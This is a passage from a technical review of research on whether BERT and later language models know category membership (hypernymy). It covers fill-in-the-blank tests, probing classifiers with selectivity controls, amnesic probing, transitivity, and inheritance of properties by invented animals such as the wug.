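Ravichander and colleagues also tested 186 of the nouns in sentences from Wikipedia. They removed the noun and checked which of the nine category words BERT put in its place, as in "A ___ perches in its nest". They chose the sentences by hand so that only the right category fitted. Each sentence also had to stay true when the category word replaced the noun. "The largest salmon caught in the lake was 150cm" fails this condition because someone may have caught a larger fish of another kind.

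BERT scored 73.66% here, but it was right in all three forms for only 62 of the 186 nouns (33.33%). Always choosing the most common category in this smaller set would have given the right answer for 59 nouns (31.72%).

The third form, on which BERT's result looks very poor, tests something different from the other two. It omits the word "robin", so a reader who has never heard of robins can still tell that the thing perching in a nest is a bird. BERT could therefore fail this form even if it knows that robins are birds, or pass it without knowing that.

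### Word vectors beat BERT on plurals

The study's comparison systems cast doubt on what the consistency test measures. Three of them, word2vec, GloVe and FastText, are older methods that learn from large amounts of text and give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Ravichander and colleagues gave these systems no sentence at all. They simply chose the category word whose vector **v** pointed most nearly in the same direction as the noun's vector **u**, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

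$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Another comparison gave BERT only the noun and a gap ("robin ___"), leaving out the words that express the relation. The last column of the table shows the share of items correct in the singular that were also correct in the plural.

| System | Singular | Plural | Both | Singular successes kept |
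|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.53% | 44.10% | 36.63% | 54% |
| BERT, noun and gap only | 30.56% | 39.76% | 20.66% | 68% |
| word2vec | 60.59% | 54.69% | 43.75% | 72% |
| GloVe | 58.16% | 50.17% | 35.24% | 61% |
| FastText | 12.15% | 11.11% | 1.91% | 16% |
| Always the commonest category | 22.92% | 22.92% | 22.92% | 100% |

BERT scores highest on the singular sentences, but word2vec beats it by more than ten points on plurals and by seven on the paired score. On Ettinger's 18 nouns, word2vec and GloVe got every plural right, while BERT got 77.78%. FastText's scores show that not every set of word vectors works.

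Word2vec's score measures only how similarly two words are used. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so "robin" is as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "robin". Word2vec therefore cannot represent the asymmetry of category membership, yet it passed the consistency test more often than BERT. A model can pass the test using word similarity alone, although failing it is still some evidence against a general grasp of categories.

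The closed list makes the test easy, because birds, buildings and vegetables are so different that a model can often choose correctly from a rough sense of a word's topic. Adding "reptile" or "nest" to the list would make the test harder.

### Memorised pairs and familiar words

Ravichander and colleagues suspected that BERT was recalling sentences it had seen. They looked for hypernym pairs that appear in the form "X is a Y" in Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text. BERT was right 78.34% of the time on those pairs, and they suggest that it may be working as "a sophisticated n-gram index", a store of word sequences.

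The study does not report which test the figure comes from. If it is the singular test, BERT did about 11 points better on seen pairs than on the set as a whole. That supports some role for memory, but it does not show that BERT relied on memory alone. Always giving the most common category would score 22.92%. BERT's accuracy on unseen pairs would be that low only if seen pairs made up about 80% of the set, and the study does not report their share. Nouns in seen pairs may also be more familiar in general, which would help a system that had learned about robins from many different sentences.

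The effect of word frequency was smaller. Nouns that BERT classified correctly occurred in Wikipedia 5,098 times on average, and the others 4,360 times. This 17% difference is statistically significant, but frequency would be a poor predictor of which nouns BERT gets right.

Frequency matters more when a test includes rare words. In *Rare Words* (2019), Schick and Schütze scored hypernym predictions by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct word ranks first, one half if it ranks second, and so on. BERT-large averaged 0.28 for words that occurred fewer than ten times in a Wikipedia corpus, 0.35 for those that occurred 10 to 99 times, and 0.46 for more frequent ones. They used each word's best result across several sentence patterns, so one badly worded sentence is unlikely to explain the gap.

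Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, found only negligible correlations between word frequency and performance in six models. But they used only words that are single items in every model's vocabulary, which excludes most rare words. Their results are compatible with findings of a frequency effect if frequency matters mainly for rare words. People also know more about robins than about imarets, so a frequency effect alone does not show that a model is merely reciting.

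### Objections to the plural test

"A robin is a ___" needs a noun or the start of a noun phrase, but "Robins are ___" can also continue with "small", "common" or "singing". The closed list excludes such words, but BERT may have assigned low probabilities to all nine words on it, and "trees" only needed a higher probability than the other eight to rank first.

The noun-and-gap scores support this objection. Adding "is a" in the singular raised BERT's accuracy from 30.56% to 67.53%, while adding "are" in the plural raised it only from 39.76% to 44.10%. BERT apparently got little information from "are" about what kind of word to supply, so many of its plural failures may come from the question's wording rather than ignorance about robins.

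A clearer plural sentence would be a better test. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models newer than BERT with such sentences in Italian. Each sentence listed ten members of a category and continued "are types of", and the models had to name the category. They were almost perfect on animals and vehicles but poor on furnishings, hobbies and stationery. Plural wording evidently doesn't prevent models from naming a category, though ten examples give far more help than one.

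Another explanation for "cars are trees" is that BERT favours some words whatever the question. In the six plural examples that Ravichander and colleagues print, "trees" and "fish" each appear among the top three answers four times. A tester could correct for such preferences, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, did for sentences that ask for a member of a category. They took the log probability of each answer *y* and subtracted its log probability when the model was asked for a wrong answer:

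$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{correct answer wanted}) - \log p(y \mid \text{wrong answer wanted})$$

A common word scores high on both terms, so the subtraction removes most of its advantage. With raw probabilities, the model Gemma-2-9b-it scored a correct member of a category above an incorrect one 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The correction raised this to 81.2% without any training, so raw probabilities had made the model look much worse at telling members from non-members than it was. Ravichander and colleagues ranked the nine categories by raw probability, so their scores may also be too low.

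The singular test has the opposite problem of sometimes giving the answer away. As Cao and colleagues point out, Ravichander and colleagues chose "a" or "an" to fit the correct category. "Insect" is the only one of the nine words that begins with a vowel, so "A bedbug is an ___" has only one grammatical answer on the list. BERT uses such clues. When Ettinger changed "A hammer is a ___" to "A hammer is an ___", BERT-large's top five answers went from "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device" to "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". The plural sentences have no article, so for insects at least, part of the drop may come from losing this clue.

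These objections weaken the conclusion that BERT lacks a general grasp of categories, but they do not restore the original claim that it has one. If BERT produces "vehicle" for "car" only in a familiar sentence pattern, its success with that pattern is weaker evidence that it knows what a car is.

### Other wordings

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, examined how much the result depends on the test sentence. They tested BERT-base on 863 nouns from 25 categories, with its whole vocabulary as candidate answers. They left out plural sentences because BERT's vocabulary splits many plural category words into several tokens. The table shows how often the expected category ranked first, with "apple" as an example noun.

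| Wording | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| An apple is a type of ___. | 16.2% |
| A corpus sentence containing "apple", then "An apple is a ___." | 29.7% |
| An apple is a ___. | 30.3% |
| My favorite ___ is an apple. | 35.7% |
| A handwritten sentence about the apple, then "An apple is a ___." | 42.5% |
| a ___, such as an apple | 48.3% |
| An apple is a ___. So is a pear. | 51.7% |

With the same model and nouns, the best wording scored more than three times as high as the worst. The last wording reaches 57.4% if repetitions of the noun are left out of the ranking. Part of that accuracy comes from its second noun, which Hanna and Mareček took from the same category as the first. When they instead used word vectors to choose a neighbouring word automatically, accuracy was 41.2%.

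BERT-base did worst with the wording "a type of", although this wording states the relation most clearly to a human reader and avoids the choice between "a" and "an". For the colour mauve, BERT predicted "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which can be mauve but are not categories that mauve belongs to. Hanna and Mareček suggest that sentences with "a type of" are less common in the training text. If so, BERT's answers depend more on how familiar a sentence is than on how clearly it states the relation.

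The scores also understate how many answers were correct. With the "such as" wording, BERT's answer of "felony" for "embezzlement" was marked wrong because the dataset listed a different word. Hanna and Mareček checked 100 answers marked wrong by hand and judged 35 of them correct, which would raise accuracy from 48.3% to about 66%. A similar check of the "favorite" wording gave an accuracy of 76%.

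Even so, a high score for a wording can have little to do with categories. For city names, BERT often completed the "such as" wording with "few", which makes sense in a phrase like "a few, such as Minneapolis" but names no category. On a second, harder set of 1,500 words and names, its first answer to the "favorite" wording was "word" 305 times. BERT learned to produce good continuations of text, and these answers are good continuations, but giving the answer "word" for every item would not sort the items into categories.

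BERT sometimes completed "My favorite ___ is" correctly for crimes, even though people rarely write about their favourite crime. Hanna and Mareček take this as a sign that BERT learned something about categories beyond memorized text. They still conclude that the method cannot distinguish understanding hypernymy from remembering particular hypernyms.

### People and newer models

Cao and colleagues provide the human comparison that these studies lack. They gave 48 people the same gaps to fill as six models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a masked model trained on more text than BERT) and Llama 3 (a next-word model). For hypernymy, they used 687 nouns in seven wordings. They counted any suitable WordNet hypernym as correct, about nine per noun on average, rather than requiring one expected word. They also ran each sentence with both "a" and "an" and weighted the results by how often each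 article occurs in English.

Hypernymy was one of six relations in the study. For the five other than antonymy (the relation between opposites), people's most common answer was correct 54 to 75% of the time, and the best model usually scored about 30%. The models did better on hypernymy with their best wording, but still fell short of the bottom of the human range:

| Model | Best wording for hypernymy | Top answer correct |
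|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | is a subordinate type of | 22% |
| BERT-large | is a subordinate type of | 34% |
| RoBERTa-base | is a subordinate type of | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large | is a type of | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | is a | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | is a kind of | 46% |

In Hanna and Mareček's experiment, "a type of" was the worst wording for BERT-base but the best for RoBERTa-large. A test with a single wording could therefore rank two models in the wrong order. The spread of scores differed between wordings in all six models, but Cao and colleagues did not find enough evidence that it did in people. Size made little difference between the two Llama models, although the larger has almost nine times as many parameters (adjustable numbers).

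The comparison favours people in two ways. They had instructions to answer with single nouns, whereas the models only continued a sentence. Cao and colleagues also pooled four people's answers for each gap, which helps to filter out individual slips. Still, the models also confused relations that people distinguished better. The Llama models in particular had trouble telling more general words (hypernyms) from more specific ones (hyponyms).

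A model may also show more knowledge when it does not have to produce the category word. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared sentence completions with yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B, a small next-word model. On the yes-or-no questions, the score was how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", and a true category pair scored above a false one 97% of the time. Some of the false pairs used closely related words, so the test was harder than one with only unrelated words.

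The completions and yes-or-no answers agreed only in part. Their scores had a correlation of 0.76 across all the pairs, but 0.55 among true pairs alone. Gemma answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was the most probable completion, but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. A researcher using only a fill-in-the-blank test would underestimate what Gemma can report about poodles and miss its contradiction about olives.

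## Trained probing classifiers: information present and information used

Probing classifiers avoid the wording problem of fill-in-the-blank tests because the model doesn't have to produce the word "bird". Ravichander and colleagues trained one on BERT's vectors to distinguish category pairs from other pairs, and the result depended heavily on which category words were in the classifier's training data.

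### Category words seen and unseen in training

Their classifier received two nouns and had to decide whether one was a hypernym of the other. Ravichander and colleagues found a Wikipedia sentence for each noun, ran both sentences through BERT, and took one vector for each noun, **w**<sub>1</sub> and **w**<sub>2</sub>. They then joined the two vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product into one long vector:

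$$\mathbf{x} = [\,\mathbf{w}_1;\ \mathbf{w}_2;\ \mathbf{w}_2 - \mathbf{w}_1;\ \mathbf{w}_1 \odot \mathbf{w}_2\,]$$

Swapping the nouns changes the sign of the difference, which helps with a relation that holds in only one direction. A hidden layer of 300 units processed **x**, and an output layer gave probabilities for "yes" and "no".

Half the pairs were true, such as "skyscraper" and "building". Each false pair used a wrong category from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects), such as "skyscraper" and "vehicle", so a rough sense of topic was not enough to tell true pairs from false ones. In the "seen" version of the test, the category words had occurred in training but the specific nouns had not. In the "unseen" version, both were new.

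| Vectors given to the classifier | Seen category words | Unseen category words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both nouns | 92.81% | 58.48% |
| BERT, category word only | 48.36% | 47.48% |
| Older word vectors, both nouns | 62.46% | 58.15% |
| Older word vectors, category word only | 56.32% | 56.09% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The rows with only the category word test for *lexical memorisation*. If "bird" appears mostly in true pairs, a classifier can learn to answer "yes" to every pair containing "bird" and ignore the other noun. A classifier given only the category word would then do well too. With BERT's vectors, this classifier did no better than guessing, so lexical memorisation cannot explain the 92.81%.

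The check does not rule out that the classifier learned a separate rule for each category word, such as "if the category word is 'bird', answer yes when the other noun's vector lies among those of birds". Such rules would work for an unfamiliar bird but not for a category that was missing from training, which would explain the drop to 58.48%. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that their classifier found no systematic representation of hypernymy in BERT.

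The high score still depends partly on BERT, because a rule for identifying birds works on a new noun only if BERT gives that noun a vector similar to those of other birds. Such rules worked much less well with the older word vectors. But each BERT vector also reflects the sentence around the noun, so some of the clues may have come from a sentence about nests or feathers rather than from knowledge of the noun.

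The low score may be partly due to the classifier. There were only nine category words, so in the unseen version it could learn what a category is from at most eight. A classifier trained on hundreds of categories might have found a more general pattern in the same vectors. The classifier also tended to accept pairs, and 79.4% of the errors were false pairs that it accepted. If that share holds for the unseen version, it accepted about 83% of the true pairs and 66% of the false ones.

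More training data helps only if the test uses words that did not appear in training. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a classifier on over 440,000 examples from WordNet to tell which word in a pair was the hypernym. Using word2vec's fixed word vectors, it scored 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No pair occurred in both training and test, but individual words could. They included every pair in both orders to discourage memorisation. This balances the two answers, but a classifier could still learn that "direction" is usually the more general word, whichever position it is in. The 0.92 may therefore reflect how general each word is rather than how the two are related.

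### How much the classifier learns by itself

A classifier can learn a task from its own training examples, and memorisation is one case of this wider problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and with part-of-speech tagging, where a classifier assigns each word one of 45 labels such as "singular noun".

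For the comparison, which they call a *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. If "robin" drew label 17, it had label 17 everywhere. These labels mean nothing, so the language model cannot have learned them, and a classifier can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

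$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (no hidden layer) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four classifiers were almost equally accurate on real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy gives little indication of what ELMo had learned about grammar. Using a much smaller hidden layer helped, with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation, did not.

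Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. A linear classifier was more accurate on real labels with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective with the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher only because words are easier to identify from it.

The hypernymy classifier had 300 hidden units and dropout, and Hewitt and Liang's results would cast doubt on this design. But memorised labels do not help with words that are absent from training. In the unseen version, where both nouns are new, the classifier could score only about 50% on a control task, so its selectivity would be about 8.5 points. Separating the training and test words therefore serves much of the same purpose as a control task.

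Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple classifiers. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector *V* reduces uncertainty about the label *Z*:

$$I(Z;V) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid V)$$

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before the vector is known, and *H*(*Z* | *V*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's average prediction loss cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *V*), so a better classifier gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, a powerful classifier only extracts information already in the vector, and researchers should use the best one they can train.

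The argument is sound, but it makes "what is there" a very weak notion. A vector that recorded only the spelling of "robin" would contain enough information for a classifier that had learned a list of birds to identify robins as birds. Processing a sentence also cannot add information about its words that the sentence lacked, so a model's vectors can never contain more such information than the raw text. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) note in *Amnesic Probing* that Pimentel and colleagues themselves propose ease of extraction as another criterion. Ease matters more than quantity for judging understanding, because a model that has grouped robins with other birds has already done sorting that a record of spellings would leave to the classifier.

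Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that Pimentel and colleagues' control is mathematically equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, apart from terms that do not matter. In experiments, the two controls led to largely the same choice of classifiers. Zhu and Rudzicz also defended the distinction between a vector that is rich in knowledge and a classifier that has learned the task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a classifier's accuracy.

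### Information that a task does not need

Even a highly selective classifier shows only that a property is easy to read from the vectors, and the model may never use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training models on a task in which a chosen property could not help.

Researchers trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained classifiers to predict the tense of new sentences from each model's vectors.

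With one common design, probing accuracy was 82.79% for the model that did not need tense and 82.93% for the other, where chance was 50%. Probes also detected whether a subject or object was singular or plural about equally well in both models. The automatic tense labels matched an existing set only 89% of the time, so the filter was imperfect, but a few stray present-tense sentences could hardly explain such similar scores.

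Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which an earlier system had learned from other text. When models trained on the full collection started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. But some of the information arose during training. In an artificial task, models had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random places, where it had no bearing on the answer, and a classifier could still detect it with accuracy well above chance.

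BERT could easily learn information during training that it doesn't use. Its vector for "robin" may resemble those for other birds, such as "sparrow", because the words occur in the same kinds of sentence, whether or not BERT uses that resemblance to complete "A robin is a ___".

### Removing a property from the vectors

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch its output, which they call a causal intervention. Elazar and colleagues developed one called amnesic probing: they remove a property from BERT's vectors and check whether BERT gets worse at predicting words. The removal works in rounds:

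1. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
2. They delete the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction **u** of length one, each vector **h** becomes **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**.
3. They train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until no classifier does appreciably better than always giving the commonest label.

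The altered vectors then go to the layer that predicts words. Because deleting any directions may harm prediction, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They count a property as used only if removing it harms prediction more than the random deletion does.

The table gives their results for masked words, the condition that matches fill-in-the-blank tests. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the right word.

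| Property | Classifier accuracy | Commonest label | BERT unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 90.7% | 86.1% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical role (subject, object etc.) | 71.2% | 11.4% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

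A classifier could identify part of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by nearly 24 points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. Without part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final". Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words, dropping from 82% to 17% on words such as "the", compared with a drop from 43% to 34% on nouns.

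The large drop after removing grammatical role is uninformative. Removing it required deleting so many directions that nothing useful remained in the vectors, and deleting random directions did just as much harm.

The figures for phrase starts do not show that BERT never uses them, either. Elazar and colleagues removed the information at the last layer, and BERT may have already used it by then. When they removed it from earlier layers, the loss was larger for the middle layers, but still small. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may remove other properties that correlate with the target.

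Later work has questioned how precisely the method removes information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer removal methods. Random deletion hurt the model more than the original method did in two of three cases, but never more than the newer methods did. In those two cases, a researcher using the original method and following Elazar and colleagues' rule would have found no evidence that the model used the information.

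Researchers often take an even less reliable shortcut, deleting only the one direction that their classifier found and treating a small effect as proof that the model does not need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new classifier after such deletions and found that it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. For example, if a vector stores the same value twice, **h** = (*y*, *y*), deleting the first copy disables a classifier that reads only that copy, but a new classifier can read the second copy, and so can the model.

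Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. This lowered the relative accuracy of two small pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by under 3%. In one of these models, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. The tasks were simple, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but the error in reasoning would be the same for a concept like "bird".

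A high score from a probing classifier therefore supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a model's vectors, if controls rule out the classifier's own learning as the explanation for the score. The claim that the model relies on the property also requires a successful intervention.

### Hypernymy in newer models

Most evidence about hypernymy since 2020 has concerned decoding. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, examined BERT's attention, the weights that determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words. They used sentences such as "I like ravens and other animals", pairing a noun with one of three kinds of word: its category ("animals"), an equally general but wrong category ("people"), or another member of the same category ("crows"). A linear classifier given 144 attention weights per sentence identified the kind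 of pair 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Similarity in meaning cannot explain this result, because ravens are very similar to crows. Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier might only have separated sensible sentences from absurd ones, but they point out that it also distinguished the two absurd kinds with 85% accuracy. This shows that attention differs between kinds of pair, but the study does not test whether BERT uses the difference.

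In their July 2026 study of relation geometry, Cao and colleagues tested newer models under stricter conditions. They used vectors from ModernBERT, a recent masked model; Llama 3.1 8B, a next-word model; LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked text over several steps; and fastText, an older method. No word appeared in both the training and test sets, even in another form, and the two words of a pair always came from different sentences.

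The classifier chose between six relations and "unrelated". For each relation *r* it learned a matrix *W<sub>r</sub>* and computed a score from the two word vectors:

$$z_r = \mathbf{e}_w^{\top} W_r\, \mathbf{e}_v$$

The classifier's answer was the relation with the highest score. Swapping the words can change the score, so the classifier can represent a relation that holds in only one direction. Cao and colleagues also trained it on random vectors and subtracted the result, which removes what it could learn from label frequencies alone.

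The table shows the remaining scores for hypernymy. The first and third rows use F1, which combines the share of "hypernym" answers that were right with the share of true hypernyms the classifier found. The second row uses the share of pairs the classifier got right in both orders.

| Test | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising direct hypernyms | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
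| Right in both orders | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Recognising indirect hypernyms | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Before the subtraction, Llama's F1 for direct hypernyms was 0.49, and the classifier could achieve about half of that with random vectors. Even without the subtraction, the classifier was right in both orders for only a quarter of Llama's pairs. It often gave inconsistent answers for the two orders, as if "bird" could be more general than "robin" without "robin" being more specific than "bird".

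Indirect hypernyms test transitivity. The classifier trained only on direct pairs, such as "robin" with "bird" and "bird" with "animal", and then had to recognise indirect pairs, such as "robin" with "animal". It did modestly better with Llama's vectors than with random vectors on pairs up to six steps apart in WordNet, but no better at nine steps. Lin and Ng had earlier reported about 80% success for BERT when both direct pairs were classified correctly. Cao and colleagues point out that Lin and Ng's training data included indirect pairs, so the classifier could have learned transitivity from them.

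The models also stored the relation differently. In Llama, hiding the word itself did more harm than disrupting its context, while in ModernBERT and LLaDA the context mattered more for direct hypernyms.

These scores are low partly because the test is demanding. Diera and Scherp's classifier reached 75% on such pairs with Llama 3.1, but they had put both words in the same sentence, which let the model process them together. Cao and colleagues kept the words apart, so their classifier could succeed only if the positions of the separate vectors already reflected the relation. A model might identify a robin as a bird when a sentence mentions both, even if their vectors are not stored in a regular arrangement. The classifier was also linear, so it would miss a more complicated arrangement. The study is therefore good evidence against a simple, general layout for hypernymy in these three models,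 but weak evidence about what they can do with category words. All three are also much smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds an intervention. For four models and five subject areas, the researchers learned a transformation from the vectors of specific terms to the categories above them. It identified the right category 74 to 84% of the time, but less than 2% of the time after they shuffled the category labels. When they pushed a term's vector towards a different category, the model's prediction changed to match. Pushes of the same size in random directions were less effective.

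This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it links the category information to the model's output. But a model may respond to an artificial intervention through a pathway it does not normally use. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues that found this effect in other interventions. To test whether a model ordinarily relies on the information, researchers would have to remove it, confirm with a newly trained classifier that it was gone, and check whether "bird" became less probable after "A robin is a".

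## Drawing inferences from category membership

Someone who understands that robins are birds can infer that robins are animals and that they probably have what birds have, such as feathers and a beak. A model that had merely stored the pair "robin, bird" could complete "A robin is a ___" with "bird" without being able to draw either inference. On the inferential account of concepts, being able to draw them is part of having the concept.

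Robins are birds and birds are animals, so robins are animals, because category membership is transitive. Transitivity holds without exception, so penguins are animals too. The conclusion that robins have feathers relies on *property inheritance*, in which the members of a category take on its properties. Inheritance has exceptions. Penguins are birds, and birds generally fly, but penguins do not.

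### Penguins and other exceptions

Linguists call "Birds fly" a generic, a general statement that stays true even though some cases don't fit it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that conclusions from generics are *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn them. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. What we know about penguins overrides what we know about birds because "penguin" is the more specific category.

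An exception to one rule about a category should not cancel the other rules. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of warm blood, which we would still expect a penguin to have. Letting penguins inherit nothing goes too far if it also blocks unrelated rules, although one could argue that it is safer because a bird that is odd in one way may be odd in others. For example, yellow things are easy to see, and there is no reason to think that a yellow penguin would be an exception.

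Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models yes-or-no questions about 20 patterns of defeasible inference. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly about 96% of the time, while ten weaker models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Some questions used invented kinds, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean". The models answered those questions much as they answered the ordinary versions, so they were not just recalling facts about familiar animals.

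The models were much worse at recognising that such conclusions are not certain. Given "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it does not deductively follow that Chuck is cute, because Chuck may be an exception. The models correctly answered "no" to such questions only 25% of the time on average. When the premise began with "All cats", so that the conclusion did follow, they answered "yes" 75% of the time. They therefore accepted the conclusion about three times in four whether or not the premise allowed exceptions. They usually took account of exceptions stated in the question. When it said that Tweety does not fly, 87% of the time they did not conclude that Tweety flies.

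### Transitivity in BERT

In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) tested whether BERT's vectors reflect transitivity. They drew 1,665 chains of three nouns from WordNet, such as "humanoid", "automaton" and "artifact". Each chain supplied three true pairs: the first noun with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the third. An equal number of false pairs came from separate branches of WordNet.

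Lin and Ng took each noun's vector from BERT-base as the model processed an example sentence, then concatenated the two vectors in each pair. Their probing classifier gave each test pair the label of the training pair whose concatenated vector was closest. This classifier has no adjustable parameters, so it can learn little by itself.

It labelled 72.6% of all test pairs correctly, but only 65.2% of the true ones. Lin and Ng then found that it accepted the outer pair, such as "humanoid" and "artifact", in 66.2% of the 666 test chains and in 82.4% of the chains where it had accepted both inner pairs. Perfect consistency would have made the second figure 100%, so they concluded that BERT does not fully obey transitivity.

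The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% may look like partial transitivity, but the classifier could produce it without any. The squared distance between a test pair (**a**, **c**) and a training pair (**a**′, **c**′) is a sum of two separate parts:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}' \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{c} - \mathbf{c}' \rVert^2$$

Suppose the classifier tends to accept any pair whose first noun resembles other specific nouns and whose second resembles other general ones. If it has accepted "humanoid" as a first noun and "artifact" as a second in separate pairs, it will probably accept the two together, even if BERT's vectors don't relate them to each other.

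The training data also contained outer pairs, the weakness that Cao and colleagues pointed out. This may be why Lin and Ng found almost the same accuracy on true pairs for nouns four steps apart in WordNet (65.6%) as for nouns one step apart (65.8%).

### Inheritance by invented animals

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested property inheritance with pairs of sentences about known animals, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model was right if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin". This pair is hard because a model that had learned only that birds fly could not tell the two sentences apart. Across 22 models, including BERT and GPT-2, accuracy was much higher when the wrong noun was random than when it resembled the right one.

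The researchers then introduced an invented animal, the wug, and said what kind of animal it was, so the model had to apply the property to a new word. The hardest versions added a second invented animal, the dax, as a distraction. The table shows average accuracy on the animal sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

| What comes before "a wug can fly" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the test uses "a robin" instead of "a wug") | 67.1% |
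| A wug is a robin. | 68.9% |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. | 47.2% |

The models did as well with a wug as with a robin, but this does not show that they passed the robin's properties on to the wug. A model could succeed by associating "robin" with "fly", since both words still appear. When a dax is added, "robin" and "penguin" both appear whichever animal the last sentence is about, so the model has to track which animal is the robin and which is the penguin. Accuracy with the dax present, averaged over the two orders, was only 53.2%.

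The larger next-word models tended to assign the property to whichever invented animal came last. Even on items where it got the original fact right, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly only about 24% of the time when the dax came second, which is worse than guessing.

Misra and colleagues also found successes that inheritance cannot explain. If a model wrongly rates flying as more likely for penguins than for robins, consistent inheritance should also lead it to the wrong answer about wugs. In the version without a dax, models still gave the right answer in 41.3% of such cases. The averages imply that they were right in roughly 82% of the cases where they had the original fact right. Whether the models answered correctly about wugs therefore depended only loosely on whether they had the facts about robins and penguins right.

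These models had no instructions or examples showing what the task was. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave both to 12 models, most of them newer. With up to six worked examples, many models improved from chance to about the level of their knowledge of the real animals. The earlier tests therefore underestimated what models of this kind can do.

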